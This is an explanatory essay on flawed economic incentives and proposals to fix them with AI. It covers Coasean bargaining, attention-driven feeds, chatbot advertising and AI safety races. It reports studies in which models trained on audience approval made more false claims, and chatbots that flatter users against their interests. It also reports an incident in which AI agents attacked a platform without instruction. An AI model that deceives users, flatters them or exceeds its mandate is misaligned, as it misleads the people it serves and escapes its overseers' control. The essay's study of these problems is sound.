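# Using AI to Correct Flawed Economic Incentives: Proposals and Their Feasibility

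## What does it mean to say that an economic incentive is flawed?

An economic incentive is a reward or cost, such as a price, a wage, a fine or a share of advertising money, that leads a person or firm to choose one action over another. An incentive is flawed when the choice that most benefits the person or firm leaves people as a whole worse off. Economists have studied such cases for more than a century, and their usual remedies are taxes, regulations and private contracts. Recently, some writers, including some at AI companies, have proposed AI as a further remedy. AI systems would do the measuring, negotiating and checking that make the older remedies expensive or sometimes impossible.

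Suppose a factory owner gains 100 a year from burning cheap coal, while the smoke costs the neighbours 150 a year in medical bills and lost rent. The owner keeps the 100 and pays none of the 150, and so burns the coal. Together, the owner and neighbours are 50 a year worse off than if the owner had not burned it.

### A harm without a price

The 150 is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in deciding on it and that the price does not reflect. It can arise even when the owner means no harm and calculates correctly. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, explains that firms generally produce too much of what harms outsiders and too little of what benefits them. Research is the standard example of a benefit, because the firm that pays for it cannot collect from everyone who later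 builds on it.

The smoke is also a market failure, meaning that people trading in their own interest have reached an outcome that could be made better for some without making anyone worse off. The owner still burns the coal, even though both sides would prefer a deal in which the neighbours paid the owner 120 to stop. The owner would then have 120 instead of 100, and the neighbours would lose 120 instead of 150.

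Not every harm is a market failure. If the same smoke earned the owner 200, stopping it would cost the owner more than it saved the neighbours. The neighbours might still have a strong claim to compensation, but that is a question of fairness, which the economist's sum does not settle. The sum also counts a unit of money the same whether it belongs to a rich owner or a poor neighbour.

### Taxing the harm or bargaining over it

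The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they cause. Suppose burning coal in a furnace causes harm of 150. An owner who gains 100 from burning it would stop rather than pay a Pigouvian tax of 150. An owner who gains 200 would pay the tax and continue, which is the better result because the gain exceeds the harm. The tax is attractive because the government doesn't need to know what the coal is worth to the owner, though it does need to know the amount of harm. If officials overlook the medical bills and set the tax at 80, the owner who gains 100 will keep burning coal.

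Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, thought economists were too quick to recommend this tax. He argued that harm runs both ways, because the smoke hurts the neighbours but a ban on smoke hurts the owner, and that the sensible aim is to avoid the more serious harm. He then showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach that result by themselves. Settling an externality by private payment is now called Coasean bargaining.

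Bargaining works in the factory case whichever side has the legal right, and the right affects only who ends up richer. If the owner has a right to make smoke, the neighbours will offer between 100 and 150, and the owner will accept and stop. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the owner would have to offer them at least 150 for permission, more than the 100 the owner would gain from making smoke, so the smoke still stops.

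In Coase's example, a cattle-raiser's animals trample a farmer's crops, and adding a third steer destroys another $3 worth. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays $3 in damages for the third steer. If he is not liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 not to keep it, and he gives up that money if he does. Keeping the steer costs him $3 either way, so he chooses the same herd size.

This result assumes costless bargaining, so it is not a claim that markets clean up pollution, as readers sometimes think. Coase called the assumption "a very unrealistic assumption", and much of the rest of his article is about what happens without it. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other party, agreeing terms, and checking and enforcing a deal. In the factory example, a deal creates a gain of 50. If the harm is spread over 1,000 households, each loses only 0.15. If finding the residents, persuading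 them and drawing up the contract costs 0.06 per household, the total is 60, which is more than the gain, so the deal never happens. The outcome then depends on who holds the legal right at the start, because the smoke continues if the factory owner holds it and there is none if the neighbours do.

Coase compared bargaining with three alternatives. A single firm could buy both the factory and the houses, and its manager, seeing the 100 and the 150 in the same accounts, would put out the furnace without negotiating. The government could regulate, which he thought most promising where smoke affects many people, though he warned that officials are fallible, face political pressure and write general rules that fit some cases badly. Or everyone could leave the problem alone, if every remedy would cost more than the harm. He gave no general ranking, because the choice depends on what each arrangement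 costs in practice.

AI could make such deals possible by lowering their cost. If software cut the cost of the factory deal from 60 to 5, the deal would go through with 45 left to share. But the same software might also make it cheaper for a regulator to measure smoke, or for a large firm to manage a thousand houses. Enthusiasts for AI bargaining tend to overlook that cheaper computation does not by itself favour bargaining over these alternatives.

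Helbling adds that, besides low transaction costs, bargaining needs well-defined property rights and parties who know the same facts. He considers private deals over the atmosphere hopeless because nobody owns it and nobody can exclude others from its benefits.

### Private information and the design of rules

The owner knows that the coal is worth 100, but the neighbours do not, so he may insist on 140 while they claim that they cannot pay more than 110. The two sides may then fail to reach a deal, even though any price between 100 and 150 would have suited both. If the deal needs every household's signature, one person may also hold out, withholding consent to get a larger share.

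Mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with flawed incentives, studies rules that lead self-interested people with private information to a chosen kind of result. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a guide to the work that won that year's economics prize, explains it with the sale of a piano. Erika owns the piano and Peter might buy it. They name their prices at the same time, and if his is higher than hers, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

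If both named their true values, every worthwhile sale would take place. But Erika does better by asking for slightly more than the piano is worth to her. She loses only sales that would have gained her almost nothing, and she gets a better price in the rest. Peter bids low for the same reason. If each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best they can do is trade only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to Peter than to Erika. That loses 7 of every 16 sales that would have benefited both, although these are the ones with the least to gain.

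The piano rule lacks incentive compatibility, the property of a rule under which each participant does best by reporting truthfully and doing as the rule intends. Better rules exist for many problems, but economists have proved that no voluntary scheme for a sale like this one captures every worthwhile trade, and a more skilled negotiator cannot change that. The Nobel Prize guide also warns that people with the power to choose an institution will not necessarily choose an efficient one, and that their choice is likely to reflect "the interests of the designer". The same warning applies to whoever writes the rules for an AI system.

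### When rivals harm each other

So far the harm has fallen on outsiders. In the next example, two factories, A and B, share a lake. Each gains 100 by dumping waste in the water, but that waste costs the other factory 150. The table gives A's result first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B dumps |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −150, 100 |
| **A dumps** | 100, −150 | −50, −50 |

If B holds back, A gets 100 by dumping and 0 by holding back. If B dumps, A loses 50 by dumping and 150 by holding back. Dumping is therefore A's dominant strategy, a choice that is best for one party whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both dump and each loses 50, when each could have had 0 if both had held back.

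Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested robbers, each of whom can go free by confessing while the other stays silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), only the order of the payoffs matters: each player does best by cheating while the other shows restraint, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual cheating, and does worst by showing restraint while the other cheats. Each factory owner can understand all of these payoffs and still dump.

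In a competitive race, each party gives up something all of them value, such as safety, because holding back alone means losing. The structure is the same as in the table, with skipping safety tests in place of dumping. The problem could be fixed if A and B could sign a contract that penalizes dumping, and someone could detect the dumping and collect the money. Any penalty above 100, such as 120, would make holding back the dominant strategy.

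Real people behave less predictably than the table implies. When the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950, the players did not cheat in every round. Repetition lets each side reward or punish the other's last move, which is impossible in a single irreversible contest.

An incentive can also be flawed because payment depends on a measurable proxy, such as clicks, for something valued that is hard to measure.

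### Moloch and the gardener

The idea that AI might cure such problems owes much of its popularity to *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014). It collects 14 examples of people stuck in arrangements that hardly anyone wants, including arms races, fish farms that pollute the lake they share, and corporate subsidies. Alexander named the pattern after Moloch, a god to whom worshippers sacrificed their children in exchange for victory in war. When competition is intense enough, someone gets ahead by giving up something everyone values, and the others must do the same or lose. They all end up in about the same relative positions as before, but without the thing they valued.

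Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and deliberate coordination had so far held the process back. He expected technology to weaken these restraints. As a solution, he proposed a "gardener", a superintelligent AI with human values and enough power to overrule every competitor.

Alexander's diagnosis has held up better than his proposed solution. The blog Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that his pessimism depends on people being entirely selfish, and that a little decency would change the outcome. Governments did agree to ban the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, which gives this objection some support. The organisations most likely to build the gardener are competing in just the kind of race it is meant to end, and everyone else would have to trust the winner. Alexander acknowledged that central control brings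 a risk of tyranny, but preferred it to the alternative.

Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who now makes films and podcasts about science, took the idea to a wider audience. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she credits Alexander and describes Moloch as competition that creates negative externalities. Her examples range from beauty filters on Instagram to AI companies that give up safety for speed. She also recorded a long conversation, *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, with Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which works on public understanding of catastrophic risks. They treat AI mostly as a source of extra pressure on an economic system that already rewards the wrong things. Neither promises that AI will fix that system, and Boeree told Hear This Idea that AI might solve the problems or amplify them.

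### Law for AI companies and AI as the tool

Discussions of Moloch and AI often conflate two projects that have little in common. One is to change the incentives of AI companies through ordinary legal measures such as liability for damage, mandatory testing, taxes and fines. Boeree leans toward this approach, and calls regulation the best mechanism so far for limiting the harm that industries do to outsiders. It treats AI companies much as Pigou treated factories, and doesn't require AI to do anything clever.

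The other project uses AI to change incentives, whether in AI companies or in coal, housing and advertising. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, gives an example in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines that everyone has a personal AI agent, a system that acts for its owner over many steps by searching, negotiating and paying. Such agents would cut the cost of arranging the thousand-household deal enough for it to happen. Krier shares much of Alexander's diagnosis but rejects the gardener, because he regards a single all-knowing AI as a return to central planning. He wants the intelligence spread among the people doing the bargaining.

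Other writers share the premise about costs. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, says that AI is already collapsing transaction costs. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents in digital markets, predicts that AI will reduce them dramatically. A funder's vision and an economic forecast are reasons to test the premise, but they can't substitute for tests.

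The proposals below all use AI to correct flawed incentives. Ordinary law is sometimes an alternative, since a well-set tax on smoke may achieve the same result as a million negotiating agents, and far more simply. The proposals also often depend on law. Agents cannot trade a right to clean air until a legislature or a court has decided who holds it, and a contract between two factories is worth little without someone to enforce it.

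- Re-ranked feeds would use AI to order social media posts by something better than clicks. The flaw is a bad proxy.
- An AI-run market intermediary would buy on behalf of many consumers and pay sellers by the outcomes those consumers value. It goes after the gap between what sells and what does the buyer good.
- Bargaining agents would settle harms like the factory's smoke by private payment, and are aimed at transaction costs.
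- AI-supported agreements between rivals would make promises easier to check and enforce, so that a competitive race no longer punishes whoever holds back.
- AI-designed taxes and rules address policymakers' ignorance of how people will respond to a new rule, including how they will try to get around it.
- Cheap AI monitoring is for harms that escape any charge because nobody has measured them. Without it, or something like it, no one knows that the smoke costs 150.

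## Does competing for attention make AI systems mislead and flatter people?

A social media company earns most of its money from advertisers, who pay for views and clicks, so it wants people to keep looking. It builds software to choose what each person sees next. Nobody can measure whether an evening on the site was well spent, so engineers train the software to predict engagement, meaning measurable behaviour such as clicks, replies and viewing time. But people also click on things they would rather not have seen, such as an insult to their own side. The better the software gets at predicting clicks, the more of those things it will show.

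The usual explanation of why competing for attention goes wrong is that platforms promote what holds people's attention, which may not be what they would prefer on reflection. Much of this is uncontroversial. Twitter's ranking software in April 2023, for example, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and spending at least two minutes on it. It is harder to establish that people's attention and their considered preferences differ, since someone who spends an hour on angry posts may simply like them.

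### Angry tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking software would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order. Because participants had chosen whom to follow, the recent tweets served as a baseline for measuring what the ranking added.

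The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary). By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers feeling somewhat worse about the other side.

The study's results are mixed on whether people wanted these tweets. Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall, by 0.06. Political tweets were the exception, and participants liked the ranked ones less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. Together, these findings support the usual explanation for political content, but they don't show that engagement ranking generally shows people things they dislike.

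Asking people what they want doesn't remove the problem either, because what they value on reflection can still be bad for everyone else. In a small forerunner of the AI re-ranking experiments described later, Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own ratings. The re-sorted feeds were less angry and less partisan, but the hostile tweets that dropped out were mostly attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

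The study covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues also cite a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that ranking had no significant effect on how much people disliked the other party. Neither study measures how writers respond when they learn that anger gets them more readers, and their response could make the long-run effect larger.

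### An app that users would pay to lose

Platforms often answer such criticism by pointing out that people keep coming back. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether this means people are better off. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put prices on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram.

Students first named the smallest payment for which they would switch off their own account. The researchers said they would later draw a random amount and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less. Exaggerating could only make a student miss an offer worth taking, so the method is incentive-compatible. The researchers then changed the question to cover other people at the student's university. The table gives the averages from *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the researchers' summary for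 policymakers.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User quits alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| User quits, and some others probably do too | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participants at the university quit (answers from users) | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| All participants at the university quit (answers from users and non-users) | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

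The average TikTok user is better off keeping the app than quitting, whether the other users stay or some of them leave. Yet the same user would pay to have everyone off it. The two factories on the lake were in much the same position.

Among users who preferred a world without the app, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. Each new user imposes an externality by making life a little worse for those who stay off the app. By comparison, only 5% of students preferred a world without Maps, an app with no social side.

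The finding is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average payment was small and only 46% of users would have paid anything. Even for TikTok, the answers are somewhat inconsistent, since 60% of users would have paid for a four-week shutdown but only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app. Perhaps many of them only wanted a temporary break. Bursztyn and colleagues also acknowledge that students are not typical of all users.

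Still, the experiment shows that heavy use is poor evidence of benefit, and that a better proxy would not fix everything. Even if TikTok's software gave each user exactly what that user wanted, people who stayed away would still miss out. A more enjoyable feed might even make it harder to stay away, because there would be more to miss. Chatbots are less exposed to this problem because people talk to them in private, so non-users are not left out of a group.

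### Moloch's Bargain

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to win attention could change what it claims as well as what it selects, because it writes its own text, while a feed only chooses among posts that people have written. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

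The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, then simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on both versions and voted for one.

El and Zou used the audience's reactions to train the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate only the version that won the vote, along with the reasoning the model had written beforehand. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, to help it learn which parts of a message had worked. They then had GPT-4o check messages about products, candidates and articles that the models had not seen in training, and used human raters to confirm that its checks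 were accurate. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Flagged behaviour | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, votes only | Qwen, votes and comments | Llama, untrained | Llama, votes only | Llama, votes and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
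| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Nearly every rate rose, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The flagged messages include both invented selling points and small factual errors. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case left out the material. After text feedback, the model described the case as "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description did not mention. In another, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

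The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, refers to Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more false posts in every hundred. The accompanying "7.5% engagement boost" is an excess win rate. After training, Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version in about 57.5% of contests, 7.5 percentage points above the 50% expected between equal rivals. The experiment had no real users, so it did not measure clicks or viewing time.

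For sales and elections, El and Zou's abstract combines results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama trained on votes only, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained on votes and comments. The 4.9% gain in vote share also comes from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populism reported with it come from Qwen.

El and Zou's results only loosely fit their title, which they took from Alexander's essay and which suggests that a model wins by giving up honesty. Training on votes gave Qwen almost no advantage in sales (0.08 percentage points), but its misrepresentation rose by more than half. Llama's social media posts won more contests after training and contained less disinformation. The two models' disinformation rates on social media were six points apart before training and less than one point apart after text feedback. This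 might mean that the simulated audience pulled both models toward the same style of post, but two models are too few to be sure.

The false claims also cannot explain most of the gain in wins. After text feedback, Llama beat its untrained version in 55.9% of sales contests, a gain of almost 6 percentage points, but the share of its pitches containing a misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 points. Even if each of those extra pitches had turned a certain loss into a win, about 95% of the gain would have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. On this evidence, a seller could check each pitch against the product description, discard the false ones and keep nearly all the extra sales. The check would be necessary because the model made false claims without being asked to.

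El and Zou checked one result with real people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This was very close to the simulated audience's figure, so the simulation predicted people's choices well for this model and task. They did not run the same check for elections or social media.

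A more serious weakness is that no buyer in the experiment, real or simulated, ever receives the watch case and finds that it isn't silicone. Real sellers face returns, bad reviews and laws against deceptive advertising. Assuming that nobody discovers a false claim is therefore unrealistic for watch cases, but less so for a campaign statement or a post about a distant bombing.

### Flattery

People who ask for personal advice also seldom learn whether it was right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. They gave 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. The models endorsed the user's actions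 49% more often than human advisers did.

Some of the cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. In one case described by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had hung a bag of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was wrong. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

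Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot were more certain that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

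Yet they rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. A company that trains its models on users' ratings, or drops changes that make users leave, would therefore tend to make them more flattering without anyone planning it. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already.

These percentages should be read cautiously because the study compared flattery with criticism. According to an earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The study had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval. Some of the 13% may therefore come from people wanting to avoid being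 scolded, and a tactful chatbot that was willing to disagree might lose far fewer users. The study also recorded only what participants said they intended to do, and the researchers did not track who came back.

The experiments show that people can prefer an adviser that leaves them with worse judgment, but not that advertising is to blame. Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025, before ChatGPT carried any ads, and several were open models that anyone can download and run. Training models on people's immediate approval is enough to explain the flattery, regardless of who pays for them.

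### Who pays for a chatbot

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company planned to show them below the chatbot's answers, to free users and to subscribers to the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that by the end of August, ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion.

Advertising is a small part of OpenAI's income. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn put the company's total revenue that month at a rate of $40 billion a year, which makes advertising about 2.5% of it. Most of the rest comes from subscriptions, business contracts and fees from companies that use OpenAI's models in their own software. But the great majority of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users are free users, who see the ads, so advertising affects the typical user's experience much more than it affects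 the company's revenue.

OpenAI plans for that share to grow. In April it expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. In October, Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT works on an answer. OpenAI has promised to keep at least one plan free of ads, though *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI had not ruled out ads on other paid plans.

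Its rivals have made different choices. Google said in January that it had no plans for ads in its Gemini app, but *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports that ads were appearing in its search engine's AI answers by November. Anthropic markets its chatbot Claude as ad-free and attacked OpenAI's plans in a Super Bowl commercial.

A company that sells ads in its chatbot might favor advertisers' products in the answers, or train the chatbot to keep people talking so that it can show them more ads. OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, thinks these promises sound like those Google and Facebook made in their early days.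 He points out that OpenAI also reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users.

There is little evidence on whether ads have changed chatbots' answers. OpenAI reported during its trial of ads that they had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. These are the company's own figures, and trust is the wrong thing to measure. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the flattering chatbot more than the critical one, so a chatbot could become more sycophantic while its trust scores stayed level or rose. A better test would ask a chatbot the same questions with and without ads, and compare the accuracy of its answers, the products it recommends and how readily it agrees with the user.

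OpenAI already has commercial reasons to promote ads more aggressively. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click on a ChatGPT ad is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser who wants the same return as on Google, but one advertiser paid $1.72. A single account is weak evidence about prices in general. But if the price fell from $1.72 to $0.26, OpenAI would need more than six times as many clicks to earn the same money. It could get them by showing more ads, matching them more closely to users, or keeping users in conversation for longer.

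### Where accuracy pays

Subscriptions, often proposed as the cure, weaken the incentive to waste people's time much more than the incentive to flatter them. A customer who pays a flat monthly fee brings in the same money from ten questions as from a thousand, and the thousand cost more to answer, so the company has no reason to want that person's time for its own sake. But it does want the person to renew, and the participants who said they would return to the flattering chatbot are the kind of customers it would hope to keep. Paying the company according to how things turn out for the user would address flattery more directly, if anyone could measure those outcomes.

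Competition can also reward accuracy, at least where customers can check the answers. A programmer soon finds out whether the code runs, and a company that pays for thousands of answers a day can test a sample and switch to a rival. These customers provide much of AI companies' revenue, so the companies have a strong reason to make their models accurate. But a model trained to be right about code may still flatter someone who asks about a quarrel with a sister, since the sister isn't there to give her side.

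Companies respond when flattery becomes obvious. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after users complained that it was absurdly flattering. Milder flattery is harder to notice, so competition is less likely to discourage it. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and those who saw their adviser as more objective were swayed more. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct this by itself, and suggest that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before releasing them.

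## Why would competing firms do what harms them all?

When a company flatters its users, it gains and they lose. In some markets the companies lose too, and they carry on even though they can all see the loss coming, as the two factories on the lake did. Researchers have described two similar traps in AI. Laboratories racing to build the most capable system may skip precautions they would all like to take, and firms that replace workers with AI may be laying off one another's customers.

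### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI safety as a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

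Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. How it values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1. Their capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner always succeeds. But a team that lowers its safety to about 0.82 wins two races in three, which raises its chance of a successful win to 54%. The rival's best reply is then about 0.70, the best reply to that is about 0.62, and so on. They stop at 0.50, where neither team gains by cutting further. Each team now has only a 25% chance of a successful win, and the chance of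 disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from a further small cut equals the loss. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, the top of the capability range. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* times the enmity *e*. The loss is the extra risk in races the team would have won anyway, which are one in *n* when there are *n* teams. Gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1.

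| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1** | 50% | 80% |
| **Enmity 0.5** | 0% | 60% |

More teams and more enmity raise the danger. A wider range of capability, μ, lowers it, because skipping precautions seldom changes who wins when one team is far better than another. If μ is 2 instead of 1, even two teams with an enmity of 1 choose complete safety.

The most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In that last case, the chance of disaster is zero when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to 33% when each team knows only its own, because a weak team realises that it can win only by taking risks, and to 42% when every team knows every capability, because a leader with a narrow lead has to take risks to stay in front. With full information, a leader's safety equals its lead divided by the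 enmity, so a lead of 0.3 over a rival with an enmity of 1 allows a safety of only 0.3. This result doesn't support hiding safety practices, because the teams in the model cannot observe each other's precautions and respond to them.

### Damage that a company cannot pay for

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that a team loses everything it hoped to gain if a disaster happens. They leave out the harm to everyone else. A court might make a company pay for that harm, but only up to what the company owns.

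Suppose a company worth $100 billion could earn $2 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $10 billion, far more than the company would earn. But the courts could take at most the company's $100 billion, so its shareholders' expected loss is only $1 billion. The release therefore leaves them $1 billion better off on average.

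Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof. Raising the fine doesn't help, because the company already stands to lose everything. A company worth $1 trillion would face the full expected cost of $10 billion and would hold the model back. Liability therefore restrains rich companies more than poor ones, and it is weakest for a company that is losing the race and has little to protect. Rules that apply before any damage occurs, such as mandatory testing, don't depend on what the company could pay afterwards.

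### What laboratories did when rivals advanced

AI companies' safety policies address the problem of careless rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. If the least careful company lowers its standards, every company with such a policy may lower its own too, though not as far.

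Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risks of its models acceptably low whatever other developers did, and to stopping training if it couldn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with measures that it plans to take regardless and more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to take alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

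"Racing to the Precipice" does not cover pledges, but its model can be used to check this argument. In the two-team example, suppose one team binds itself to complete safety and the other believes it. The other team's best response is a safety level of 0.82, which cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 12%. The team that made the pledge wins only a third of the time, but its wins never end in disaster, so its chance of success rises from 25% to a third. With five teams, the same pledge lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to about 75%, because the other four keep racing at a safety level of about 0.25 and the careful team almost never wins. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore sound if it has several determined rivals, but much weaker if it has a single rival that pays attention to what it does.

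Anthropic kept some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. The first promise resembles the behaviour of the leader in the race model, which can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead. But Anthropic made no promise to delay when its rivals are close behind and careless, which is when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest.

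GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that analysts at an AI policy research organisation first reacted rather negatively to the change, though they stressed that Anthropic was not lowering any of its existing protections. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But rivals can't count on Anthropic to pause just because it is free to, so the clarification matters less than it may seem to.

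Within months, though, two companies held back. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its rules class as critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both as evidence of growing risk. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

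In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to call on the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the others depend on other parties. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that putting safety first would have downsides but thought it worthwhile. These endorsements are weak evidence that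 the companies will slow down, because a company can want the whole industry to show restraint and still gain from racing ahead itself.

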